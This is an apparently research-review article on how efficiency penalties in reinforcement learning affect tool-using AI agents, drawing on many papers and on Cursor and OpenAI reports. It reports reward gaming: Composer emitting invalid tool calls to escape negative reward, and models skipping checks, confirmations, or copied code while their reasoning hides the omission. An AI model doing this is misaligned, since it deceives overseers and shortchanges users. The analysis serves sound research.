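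*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two modes of tool use in models of 4 and 7 billion parameters trained to solve problems with a code runner. A reactive agent thinks briefly and calls the tool often, while a deliberative agent thinks longer before each call and makes fewer calls. The paper's strongest models were deliberative, and more than 70% of their calls ran successfully.

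The deliberative mode emerged under a reward that encouraged tool calls, giving a correct answer a bonus of 0.1 for every call, up to a limit. It is therefore weak evidence for penalizing calls. The mode is also only associated with better results, and a stronger model may need fewer attempts simply because its code works the first time.

Another experiment suggests that a model can already perform well before its tool use declines. Yu and colleagues started from a model trained for long reasoning. It did well from the beginning, hardly used the tool, and drifted towards zero calls during training. When they first trained it on demonstrations of tool use, it did call the tool, but it ended up only about as accurate as a model without the long-reasoning training.

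The more accurate agent does not always make fewer calls. *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a mathematics agent that outperformed an earlier method, SimpleTIR, while making up to 0.46 more calls per problem on AIME 2025. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Wang and colleagues make: when a model can already solve many problems in text, penalizing tool calls makes it do so more often, and it may improve with practice.

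### Software tasks

Nearly all these experiments used questions with short answers, and none used a model with more than 27 billion parameters. Many comparisons also rely on a competing group's reimplementation of a method. Fang and Sun say that the OTC-PO code isn't public, so other groups have had to rebuild it from the paper. Software engineering is a useful check because a coding agent may take a hundred turns, and reading files or running tests can matter even when no single call produces the answer.

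Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Doing More with Less Tokens*, rebuilt several of these methods for coding and compared them with their own method, HERO. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 640 tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real issues from software projects. The figures are averages over three training seeds.

| Training | Issues resolved | Tokens per task |
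|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 4.5 million |
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 37.4% | 6.8 million |
| OTC-PO | 32.4% | 4.0 million |
| SlimSearcher | 37.6% | 6.3 million |
| HERO without its safeguards | 29.2% | 2.1 million |
| HERO | 40.0% | 4.5 million |

Correctness-only training raised both success and token use. OTC-PO kept token use down but lost the whole gain in success, and on a second test in other programming languages it resolved 17.0% of issues, compared with 20.0% for the untrained model. SlimSearcher kept the gain but saved only 7% of the tokens. Neither result matches those originally reported for the methods on search tasks. The difference in tasks may explain this, but so could settings that the reimplementations carried over from much shorter problems.

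HERO gives efficiency no weight until more than 60% of the attempts in a group succeed. It then compares each attempt's token count with the median for attempts with the same outcome. It clips the total advantage so that a successful attempt never gets a negative advantage and a failed one never gets a positive one. When every attempt succeeds, one that uses few tokens can still get a positive advantage while one that uses many gets zero. The incentive to be efficient therefore remains, whereas AdaTIR's clip almost removes it.

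Without these safeguards, the agent used less than a third of the tokens of the correctness-only agent and resolved 8.2 percentage points fewer issues. Li and colleagues' summary score, which divides the resolve rate by the square root of one plus the number of tokens in millions, still rose from 13.4 to 16.6. As with productivity, choosing an agent by this score alone would have meant choosing the one that resolved fewer issues.

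HERO also penalizes turns that the model generates with unusually high confidence. In coding runs, these turns more often contain repeated calls, long stretches of exploration or errors. Without this penalty, the agent resolved 37.8% of issues instead of 40.0%, and token use rose from 4.5 to 4.9 million. Penalizing these turns seems to have helped the agent finish tasks as well as save tokens.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) offers similar evidence. Its reward includes a term that targets repeated commands, and the agent trained with that term almost never repeated them. When the team removed the term, the agent repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model, and its performance on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.6%, to 49.4%.

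Runs that reach a limit need different handling on software tasks than on GAIA, where almost all of them ended in a wrong answer. *SWE-Master* (2026) found that about 20% of its coding agent's training runs ran out of tokens or turns, but that 24.3% of those had already fixed the issue and hadn't submitted the result. The team therefore submits whatever code exists when the budget runs out and gives a working fix a reduced reward, so the agent still has a reason to finish on time.

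Taking fewer steps can cost more. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) leaves the agent's reward unchanged and adds a second model that scores possible next actions. On 100 SWE-bench tasks, average steps fell from 15.2 to 12.2 and resolved issues fell from 57 to 51. The cost per task rose from 2.9 to 5.3 cents, probably because choosing each step took extra model calls that aren't counted as steps.

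## How a cost term can damage the main objective

Most of the agents trained with a cost term kept their accuracy or lost a little of it, but some cost terms do more harm. An agent can stop using its tools altogether, or learn to be brief in a way that works on its training tasks but fails elsewhere. It can also keep passing the correctness check while skipping work the check doesn't measure, such as re-running tests or asking before deleting something.

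### Collapse to zero tool calls

Ye and colleagues rebuilt OTC-PO as a baseline for CARE-PO and trained agents with both methods at three model sizes. At 27 billion parameters, the OTC-PO agent's tool calls fell to 0.01 per trajectory after step 300 of 500. In a 1,000-step run, the agent again stopped calling tools, and its success rate on the training questions also fell. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter agents didn't collapse. Size may not be the only reason, because the 27-billion-parameter runs used a higher learning rate.

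OTC-PO gives no reward for wrong answers, but that didn't prevent the collapse. The rebuilt version compares each attempt's number of calls with the fewest calls in any correct attempt from the same group. That minimum falls as the agent makes fewer calls, and one lucky guess made without any calls sets it to zero.

Once an agent has almost stopped making calls, it is unlikely to start again. At an average of 0.01 calls per attempt, at most one attempt in a hundred contains a call, so about 92% of groups of eight contain none. Every attempt in such a group has the same cost, and the update can only favour some guesses over others. If all the guesses are wrong, every advantage is zero.

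Hu and colleagues' equation for tool use also implies a slow recovery. For the same difference in accuracy, tool use changes about 25 times more slowly when 1% of attempts use a tool than when half do. Training also reinforces a rare attempt that searches only if it succeeds, and a single search seldom answers a question that takes three to five calls.

One of CARE-PO's two defences is the penalty for missing evidence, which keeps a lucky guess from earning a higher reward than a successful search within the budget.

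The other defence adds a ninth trajectory to each group of eight. This is the successful trajectory from the training data that Ye and colleagues used to set the task's budget. Suppose it took 10 calls on a task with a budget of 4, which gives it a reward of about 0.55. The table shows how adding it affects a group that has stopped calling tools.

| The agent's eight attempts | Reward of each | Advantage without the added trajectory | Advantage with it |
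|---|---|---|---|
| All guess wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.35 |
| All guess right | 1 | 0 | +0.35 |

When the guesses are wrong, the added trajectory gets an advantage of +2.83, so training pushes the model towards using tools and away from guessing. When the guesses are right, the added trajectory scores below the mean, and Ye and colleagues set its advantage to zero so that training never pushes the model away from a known solution. But the trajectory still lowers the mean, which gives the guesses a small positive advantage they wouldn't otherwise have. The method therefore helps an agent move away from zero tool use only on questions it can't answer by guessing.

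With CARE-PO, the number of calls stayed well above zero at all three model sizes. In the last fifth of training, the smallest model made no calls in 2.2% of attempts, the middle one in 1.4% and the largest in 0.3%. In the 1,000-step run, the 27-billion-parameter agent levelled off at about three calls. It also learned to adjust its calls to the budget. By the end of the standard run, its successful attempts averaged 2.6 calls with a budget of 3, and 3.5 with a budget of 4 or 5.

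It isn't clear which of CARE-PO's defences prevented collapse. Its fixed budget also removes the falling reference point, and Ye and colleagues didn't train a version without the added trajectory. When they removed the evidence charge at 9 billion parameters, calls rose slightly. But OTC-PO hadn't collapsed at that size either, so this result is little evidence of what prevents collapse.

**Forcing some attempts to do without tools.** In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) require at least two attempts in each group of 16 to be made without tools. The prompt forbids tools, and the training code disables them if the model tries to use them anyway. Chen and colleagues designed the method to reduce overuse of tools, but it is also relevant to collapse because it shows whether a question needs them.

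The reward for a right answer is multiplied by

d + (1 − d) × e^(−β × excess calls)

where d is the share of the group that failed and the excess is counted from the cheapest correct attempt. Suppose the exponential term is 0.5 for some attempt. If only 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the attempt keeps 88% of its reward. If 14 are right, it keeps 56%. The penalty is therefore weak on hard questions, where an agent most needs its tools.

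The forced attempts also help with groups in which every attempt succeeds, where GRPO amplifies even a tiny penalty. All 16 attempts can be right only if the two without tools were right, so the strongest pressure against tool calls falls mainly on questions that don't need them. Yes-or-no questions remain a problem, since two guesses that are each right 75% of the time will both be right 56% of the time.

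With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method raised the average score on four sets of search questions from 46.8 to 51.6 compared with plain GRPO, and cut calls from 2.87 to 2.08. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.5%, with about one call per problem under both methods. The main comparison doesn't include OTC-PO, so it doesn't test the method against an agent liable to collapse. The method would probably do little for an agent that had already collapsed, because its rule guarantees attempts without tools and such an agent needs attempts with them. CARE-PO's added trajectory supplies an attempt with tools.

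### Too few calls on unfamiliar questions

An agent can also cut back too far without collapsing, and tests on the kind of task it trained for may not show this. Ye and colleagues tested their agents on four sets of questions held out of training. Most of these questions need only two lookups. The table gives approximate success rates on one set, 2WikiMultihopQA, with a few figures calculated from the paper's hypervolume scores.

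| Model size | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66% | 52% | 67% |
| 9 billion | 76% | 71% | 63% |
| 27 billion | 80% | 67% | 81% |

At 9 billion parameters, CARE-PO lost 12.6 points at low effort and 5.4 at high effort. It also fell below the untrained model on the other three sets. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions, the low-effort agent averaged half a call per question and got about 43% right. The high-effort agent averaged 1.2 calls and got about 61% right, still below the untrained model.

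Ye and colleagues explain that questions needing only two lookups have few unnecessary calls to cut, so further cuts remove necessary ones. The training tasks probably contributed, because every one had a budget of at least 3 calls and came with a solution of at least 7. The agent therefore practised cutting long searches but never saw a task where two calls were already the minimum. Averaged over the four sets, the low-effort agent made 23% as many calls as the untrained model at 9 billion parameters, 35% at 27 billion and 48% at 4 billion. The 9-billion-parameter agent, which cut the most calls, also lost the most accuracy. It is unclear why the middle size cut the most, and with one training run per size it may be chance.

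OTC-PO's results at 27 billion parameters show the risk of choosing a checkpoint by its score on one benchmark. Ye and colleagues tested a checkpoint from before the collapse. It did slightly better than the untrained model on GAIA but was already 13 points worse on 2WikiMultihopQA. A developer who watched only GAIA would have seen an agent that halved its calls without losing accuracy. Hypervolume can rise despite such a loss, even when it is measured on the new questions. At 9 billion parameters, OTC-PO's hypervolume on 2WikiMultihopQA rose from 0.544 to 0.627 while its success rate fell by 5.2 points.

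### Paying for tool use instead

A penalty on tool calls can make an agent stop using tools, but rewarding the calls instead can be just as harmful, because the agent may overuse them.

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions with tools such as molecular calculators and compound databases. Each question has a known chain of tool calls, with an average length of 3.15 calls. One version of the reward measured recall, the share of these known calls that the agent made, and did not penalize extra calls. The agent made 18.33 calls per question, half of them repeats. It found 98% of the required tools, but in 97% of cases it used up its budget without giving an answer.

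The reward didn't depend on the answer, so the agent lost nothing by failing to give one. Dariani and colleagues fixed this by adding precision, the share of the agent's calls that were required, and combining the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With an F1 reward, an agent that makes exactly the three required calls scores 1. If it makes 18 calls that include those three, recall is still 1, but precision falls to 1/6 and the score to 0.29. The agent trained with this reward made 3.06 calls per question and always finished. F1 in effect includes a cost term that penalizes extra calls but not the required ones. Like other call allowances, it needs a known solution.

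The penalty for unneeded tool calls should depend on how much harm they do. The agent in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* learns to zoom in on the part of an image that matters. Zooming in on the wrong place does little harm, but the agent fails if it misses the right place. When the team cut the weight on wrongly chosen areas from 1 to 0.1, calls rose from 2.13 to 3.20 per question and accuracy on a visual search test from 42.9% to 46.3%.

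The same team tried adding a simpler bonus for using tools to the reward for a right answer. The agent called tools more often, but many calls were noisy or redundant, and it often wrote its answer before calling the tools, so those calls earned the bonus without affecting the answer. The team saw this in example transcripts and gives no rate for it. The bonus raised the average score on rotated documents from 62.6 to 71.1 but lowered average accuracy on one test of fine detail from 89.5% to 80.3%. Training in two stages, first on using the tools correctly and then on right answers alone, worked better than the bonus, scoring 77.3 on the documents and 89.4% on the detail test.

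A bonus can help, however. In *AgentMath* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a model that solves competition problems with Python gets a bonus of 0.1 for using code at all and 0.01 for each call, up to a limit of 1. Luo and colleagues compared three versions after 100 training steps, averaging accuracy over the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions:

| Bonus | Accuracy | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
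| None | 60.2% | 5.7 |
| On every answer | 61.4% | 6.2 |
| On right answers only | 62.6% | 6.3 |

Gating seems to have helped, though the differences are small and come from short runs. The choice of training groups may matter as much. Luo and colleagues exclude problems on which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong. An extra 0.01 per call hardly changes an advantage in a mixed group, but in a group of right answers it would determine the advantages under GRPO, and the agent would learn to make calls just to collect the bonus.

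### Work that the correctness check doesn't measure

Neither a bonus nor a penalty per call depends on what the call was for. The correctness check is supposed to compensate for this weakness, but it usually covers only part of what makes the work good.

Suppose a coding agent fixes a reported bug. The correctness check runs only the tests for that bug, and each call reduces the reward by 0.01. The table uses invented figures for four things a careful programmer might do. It shows how many percentage points each one adds to the success rate, first as the check measures success and then as it matters to the user.

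| Extra work | Calls | Measured gain | Gain for the user | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test for the reported bug | 1 | 10 | 10 | +0.09 |
| Run the rest of the test suite | 1 | 0.4 | 4 | −0.006 |
| Read the code that uses the changed function | 2 | 1 | 5 | −0.01 |
| Ask before deleting old records | 1 | 0 | 2 | −0.01 |

The best policy under this reward keeps the first and drops the other three. Its reward rises by 0.026, because it avoids 0.04 in call penalties and loses 0.014 in measured success. The user saves four calls but loses 11 points of success, which is a net loss of 7 points even if the user values each saved call at a full point.

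Without a cost term, the agent would have a small reason to run the full test suite and read the surrounding code. It would have no reason either way about asking, so it would probably go on asking about as often as its earlier training had taught it to. **A charge per call turns neutral work into work that lowers the reward.**

Lowering λ solves only part of the problem. The agent would run the full suite with λ below 0.004 and read the surrounding code with λ below 0.005, but it would stop asking the question at any λ above zero, because asking earns no credit from the check. GRPO makes this worse because the size of λ cancels out when every attempt in a group passes the check, so the attempts that skipped the question get full-sized positive advantages.

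Setting the penalty too high does a different kind of damage, which is easier to notice. In an experiment described in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model lost 0.005 of reward for each token it wrote. Its answers to school mathematics problems shrank from 78 tokens to 29, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The reward function counted this as an improvement, from about 0.15 to 0.21, but the developer can see the accuracy fall and lower the penalty. In the bug-fixing example, measured success drops by only 1.4 points, which could easily pass for noise.

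*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a general model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so a machine that keeps optimising the incomplete objective moves resources away from the omitted attributes. The paper gives conditions under which the person's overall utility becomes arbitrarily low.

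The result depends on a shared limit on resources, and a cost term creates one. Once each call is penalized, asking before a deletion competes with fixing the bug, and only the fix is rewarded. The extreme conclusion doesn't carry over directly, because an agent can't ask fewer than zero questions, which limits the loss. But the loss may still be large if the agent fails to confirm an irreversible step. One remedy in the paper is to let the person revise the objective over time, which in practice means looking for what the agent has stopped doing and adding it to the reward.

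Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They prove that this is nearly impossible when the agent may follow any policy, including random ones. For any two different rewards, apart from trivial cases such as a constant reward, some change of policy improves one and worsens the other, as dropping the three kinds of work in the table does.

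The theorem also applies to a plain correctness reward, so it isn't an argument against cost terms in particular. It also doesn't show that training will find the harmful change, and useful unhackable rewards do exist when the agent can choose only among a limited set of policies. However, a cost term adds a consistent push towards doing less, and much of the work that checks fail to measure is extra work.

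The chemistry agents are a small real example of an incomplete reward, because the F1 reward scores their tool calls but not their answers. After supervised training on example solutions, a version based on Llama-3.1-8B answered 69.5% of the 200 questions correctly. Reinforcement learning then raised its tool score from 94.8 to 95.9, but its correct answers fell to 64.0%, or 11 fewer questions. Two other models went from 65.5% to 68.5% and 68.0%, so the omission did not always lower accuracy.

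Adding the missing attribute isn't always simple. Dariani and colleagues also tried a reward that checked whether the final answer repeated the values the tools had returned. It required an exact match, which only 57% of numbers met, although 92% were within 1% of the right value. This made training less stable than the other F1 rewards did.

### Evidence on checking, caution and legible reasoning

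By this argument, a cost term should reduce checking, caution and explanation wherever they don't add enough correctness reward to offset the penalty. There is little direct evidence from agents that use tools. Most of the experiments below trained models without tools and penalised the length of their reasoning, and they don't measure whether an agent stops running tests or acts without asking.

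The closest case with tools comes from CARE-PO. On the clinical-trial question from GAIA, the 27-billion-parameter agent made four extra calls at high effort, all of them checks: two searches to confirm the trial's identifier and two Python runs to verify a field. At low effort, it kept only one confirming search. It answered correctly at both settings, so the extra checks did not affect correctness on this question.

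Ye and colleagues would still count some checks as waste, because their judge model labels a call removable if it keeps confirming a fact that the agent has already established. *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) goes further. It calls double-checking after a correct answer "invalid thinking" and trains models to stop doing it.

That label depends on knowing that the answer was correct. This information isn't available when the model decides whether to check, so training it to skip useless checks may also make it skip useful ones. *Correct Concise and Complete Multistage Training for Adaptive Reasoning* uses a reward that penalises only the tokens after the first correct answer, which should be the safest ones to cut. Together with supervised training, this reward shortened an 8-billion-parameter model's responses by 28% but lowered its accuracy by 1.6 points.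 For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 40% and 2.5 points.

Several papers measure self-correction by counting expressions such as "wait" or "recheck". In *Leash* (2025), a length penalty cut expressions of rethinking from 9.38 to 3.62 per response. But responses also shrank from 16,900 tokens to 6,200, so the rate stayed a little under 0.6 per thousand tokens. The model rechecked less because its responses were shorter, not because the penalty singled out rechecking.

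*ExpThink* (2026) made more selective cuts. It reduced the number of reasoning steps by 63%, while "But" became 79% rarer and "Wait" 86% rarer. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. This is evidence against the simple prediction, at least for mathematics, where the correctness term rewards any check that catches an error. However, these words are a crude measure of checking, since a model can check its work without using them.

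**A skipped check.** In *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, Luc Feron and a co-author looked for other changes. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics with a length penalty on right answers only, then gave it different tasks. One was to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one.

Before training, the model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training, it was right 84% of the time. In half of its wrong answers, it had considered the text a paragraph at a time and found nothing. It chose this shortcut at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had changed its plan as well as shortened its wording. The result comes from 100 attempts before training and 100 after, with no comparison to a model trained on the same mathematics without the penalty.

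A second task was to move one function out of a class and return all the revised code. The penalised model often left out the functions after the one it had moved. When Feron and the co-author rearranged the code so that one of those later functions needed a change, performance recovered fully. The model was skipping code it only had to copy, while still making the required edits. A judge model that read the penalised model's reasoning couldn't detect the omission, because the reasoning didn't mention it.

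In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested published models that others had trained to reason more briefly. One of the training methods, L1, uses reinforcement learning to control how long a model reasons. The table compares the original Qwen3-8B with an L1-trained version on 400 harmful requests, a set of harmful tasks for agents, and questions that the supplied text can't answer.

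| | Original | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 68.8% | 58.8% |
| Completes harmful agent tasks | 55.5% | 61.7% |
| Recognises unanswerable questions | 75.8% | 79.0% |

The model refused harmful requests less often and recognized unanswerable questions slightly more often. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with L1 refused about as often as before, but its recognition of unanswerable questions fell from 51.0% to 34.6%.

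These results don't isolate the effect of the length term, because further training of any kind can weaken a model's refusals and the comparison doesn't include a model given the same training without length control. Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither: training overwrote what the model had learned about safety, or shorter reasoning left less room to consider harm. Feron and the co-author did include a version trained without a penalty. On fraud and deception requests, they found that the penalty hardly changed how often three small models complied and mainly replaced explained refusals with curt ones.

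Evidence is mixed on whether a cost term makes a model's reasoning harder for a person to follow. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026), a model trained to be brief began to write fragments like "cosine even, sine odd" instead of sentences. Most of this disappeared in a later phase of training for accuracy, so it may be easy to reverse.

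Shorter reasoning can also be easier to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts brevity as part of legibility, since repetition and changes of direction make reasoning harder to use. But it also tests whether a weaker model can finish a partial line of reasoning, which would expose reasoning that is short because it leaves out steps.

Anyone monitoring a model also needs its reasoning to show what the answer depended on. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion, and looking at cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. Arora and Zanette found that length penalties made models less likely to mention the hint. Feron and a co-author reproduced most of that result, then used a stricter measure that counted a mention only if the reasoning gave the hint as a reason for the answer. Naming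 the professor but claiming to ignore the advice no longer counted. On this measure, honesty about the hint rose with the length penalty in all the models they tested.

Shorter answers were already more open about the hint before training, but that explained less than half of the rise in openness under the strongest penalty. Feron and the co-author have no convincing explanation for the rest. The models were small and the finding depends on the definition, so it is risky to assume the same holds for a large agent.

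### Effects of instructions

Zeng and colleagues also tested the original Qwen3-8B with "Be concise." added to its instructions. The instruction doesn't change the model itself, so the results aren't evidence about training with a cost term, but they can show whether brevity alone does the harm. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 68.8% to 63.0%, about half the drop with L1. The average response to those requests grew from 682 tokens to 880 with the instruction, but shrank to 553 with L1. Refusals fell in both cases, so shorter reasoning can't be the only cause. On the harmful agent tasks, the instruction made the model slightly safer, whereas L1 had made it less safe.

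Instructions can also restore a behaviour that training removed. When Feron and the co-author told the penalised model to work through the spelling task step by step, it went back to checking each word. The penalty had changed the model's default behaviour but not its ability to check. Developers can use this when they know which check is missing.

Checking doesn't always add to the total cost. *RigorBench* (2026) tested coding agents that were told to plan and verify their work. These agents often used fewer tokens than agents without those instructions, because they needed fewer to recover from failed attempts. If the same holds during training, a cost penalty on the whole trajectory would favour that kind of checking. The penalty would be most likely to discourage checks whose benefit comes after the trajectory ends, such as a test that protects another part of the program.

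Some testing is wasteful. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that rerun the same tests without having changed the code. One agent tried and failed eight times to start a test with a command that couldn't find it before using the project's own test script. A penalty per call would discourage a final run of the full suite as much as this repetition. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes a scoring guide for coding agents that gives one score from 0 to 4 for precise use of tools and another for running the work and verifying the results, so an agent can't earn the second by saving calls.

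## Training agents on live use

A correctness check misses some of what users care about, and a cost term gives the agent a reason to skip work the check doesn't measure. One possible remedy is to base the reward on users' responses. To train its coding agent, Composer, Cursor records how people respond to the agent's work, turns those responses into rewards, and ships a retrained model as often as every five hours.

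### From a user's response to a new model

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

1. People use the current version of Composer, and software in the Cursor editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into reward signals.
3. The training code calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
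4. Cursor runs the new version on its evaluations, including CursorBench, its own set of coding tasks, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version and the cycle starts again.

A short training cycle matters because feedback on an old version of the model can mislead the training of a new one. If one version asks too few questions, the feedback on it will favour asking more. If a later version already asks more, training it on that feedback could make it ask too many. With a five-hour cycle, the model being trained is identical or almost identical to the one that produced the data.

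Live requests also make it harder to compute an advantage. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, but a user normally gets only one response to a request, so a bad reaction may mean either that the agent did poorly or that the request was hard. Jackson and colleagues call the objective noisy and say that seeing progress requires large batches. They don't describe the baseline they use.

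### The A/B test

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, giving different versions to different users of Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Cursor took these measurements on real users, which few of the experiments with cost terms did. But it gives no base rates, sample sizes or margins of error. If 80% of edits stayed in the code before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring that to 81.8%. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take roughly 7,300 independent edits per version, which Cursor can easily collect but a company with few users would struggle to.

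Cursor doesn't say that latency was part of the reward, so the 10.3% drop isn't evidence about cost terms. An agent can get faster for other reasons, such as making fewer failed calls.

If the first measure is a share of edits rather than of requests, an agent can raise it by not attempting risky requests. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are easy and users keep 90% of the edits, while 20 are risky and users keep 40%. An agent that attempts everything has 80 of its 100 edits kept. If it stops attempting the risky ones, users keep 72 of 80 edits, so the rate rises from 80% to 90% while users end up with eight fewer useful edits. Latency might well fall too. Composer did start avoiding risky edits, but Cursor doesn't say whether this was before, during or after the A/B test.

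### Two ways to avoid a bad grade

Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Its model, Composer, learned to emit an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those attempts never received a negative reward.

Discarding examples with broken tool calls favors those calls when a real attempt would probably be penalized. Suppose a kept edit earns 1, a rejected one earns −1, and the agent succeeds on 30% of requests of some kind. Real attempts at those requests average −0.4, so without a baseline that adjusts for difficulty, training shifts probability from real attempts to broken calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

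**Clarifying questions.** Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes. The agent learned to ask a question instead of making a risky edit, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour, but hasn't published the new version.

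Cursor doesn't link either case to a cost term, but a cost term would make both worse. A discarded run escapes the charge for its calls as well as the bad grade. A question is also much cheaper than an edit. Suppose the edit takes 10 calls, λ is 0.02, and a question takes no calls and earns 0. With p as the chance that the user keeps the edit:

| Reward | Average reward for editing | Editing beats asking when |
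|---|---|---|
| No cost term | 2p − 1 | p > 50% |
| Cost on kept edits only | 1.8p − 1 | p > 56% |
| Cost on every edit | 2p − 1.2 | p > 60% |

An agent that is 58% sure of its edit would go ahead if the reward had no cost term, but would ask the user instead if the reward penalized every call, even when the request is clear. Gating reduces this pressure to ask but doesn't remove it.

In the earlier bug-fixing example, a penalty for each call had the opposite effect and discouraged the agent from asking before it deleted records. Asking before a deletion adds a call to work the agent will do anyway, while asking instead of making an edit saves all the calls the edit would need. **A cost term can therefore make the agent ask too rarely before dangerous steps and too often instead of doing difficult work.** It can also make the agent stop early too often if an unfinished task scores better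 than a failed one.

One possible fix is to score the whole task instead of each response, and to keep counting cost until the user has a result or gives up. A question from the agent would then raise the score only if it made the final edit better or cheaper. The score would still leave out the user's time unless the designer added it.

### Cursor's penalty on effort

Cursor has published an effort penalty for training on simulated tasks, but hasn't said whether its live reward includes one. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives the curve described earlier, where x is the weighted sum of tokens, calls and turns, and each further unit of x adds less to the penalty. Cursor says this is meant to make the model quick on easy requests while letting it think longer on hard ones. The formula includes no measure of difficulty, so it depends on easy tasks ending while x is small.

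The curve also depends on a choice in the training algorithm. Cursor doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, which avoids the distortion described earlier in groups where every attempt is equally correct. To see what the division would do to the curve, take k = 1 and q = 0.5, and compare two correct attempts on an easy task with two on a long one:

| | x for the two attempts | Penalties | Advantages without division | With division |
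|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 3 and 8 | 2 and 4 | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |
| Long task | 99 and 104 | 18 and 18.5 | +0.25 and −0.25 | +1 and −1 |

Without the division, five extra units count four times as much on the easy task, which is what Cursor intends. The division makes them count the same on both tasks, so the curve has no effect in these two groups.

Cursor hasn't published the values of k and q, the weights in the sum, or a comparison with a model trained without the penalty. It also gives no figures for the parallel calls it credits to the penalty. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5, but that gain reflects everything Cursor changed between the two models.

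Other rewards cover coding style and communication, and Cursor also penalises the agent for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. This penalty discourages the agent from stopping early, at least on tasks where it has written a to-do list. The agent could avoid the penalty by not writing a list.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* claims better "effort calibration" for the next model but gives no formula. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company reused its Composer 2 recipe, so it may have kept the length penalty.

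With Composer 2.5, Cursor added a way to correct a single bad step. One call to a nonexistent tool, among hundreds of valid calls, barely changes the final reward. Cursor inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and computes the model's probabilities for that turn with the hint. It then trains the model to move towards those probabilities when the hint is absent. In principle, this could discourage a repeated search without penalising useful ones. Cursor reports using it on behaviours from coding style to communication, but doesn't mention effort.

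Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, about a later model trained with SpaceXAI, describes no effort penalty either. The training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, some of it records of how developers work with agents. Training on these records of live use is different from rewarding the model for each user's reaction. Cursor also claims that Grok 4.5 solves multistep tasks in under half the steps of comparable models. Even if that is right, comparing whole models can't show what any one reward contributed.

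### OpenAI's fine-tuning for agents

OpenAI instead let other companies train its models on their own tasks. In the basic method, described in OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a customer company supplies the prompts and a grader that scores the model's responses. It can also combine several graders in a formula and choose their weights. In the talk *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, Zi and Hang of OpenAI say these weights can balance accuracy against efficiency, which amounts to setting an exchange rate between the two.

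The version for agents lets the model call the company's own tools during training. All calls in a trajectory share an identifier, so the grader can count them. The tasks come from a prepared dataset, so this isn't live training in Cursor's sense, but OpenAI's staff advise making the dataset resemble real traffic as closely as possible.

Companies can also set a limit on tool calls. A slide in *Agent Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Hang and Zhou, 2025), another OpenAI talk, gives example rewards of −1 for runs that reach an eleventh call and 0.7 for a run that finishes within ten. Under such a rule, the first ten calls carry no penalty. If a wrong answer scores 0, an agent that still lacks evidence after ten calls should guess rather than make another call. Hang says that models learn to stay within the budget while matching or exceeding their original performance, but gives no experiment that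 isolates the effect of the penalty.

The talks do include some figures for particular agents:

| Agent | Reward | Change in results | Change in tool use or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test on financial reports | Judge model's score, with a cap of 10 calls | Validation reward 0.53 → 0.65 | Fewer calls and reasoning tokens |
| Cognition, choosing files to edit | F1 for the chosen files | Up 10 points | 8–10 turns → about 4 |
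| Qodo, answering questions about code | Recall of relevant facts | Recall 0.68 → 0.74 | 10–15% fewer tool-call steps |
| Ambience, assigning medical billing codes | Not described | F1 up 5 points | Response time down 18% |

In the financial test, the agent had to find the right report among 2,800 documents before it could answer. The gain took about 50 training steps.

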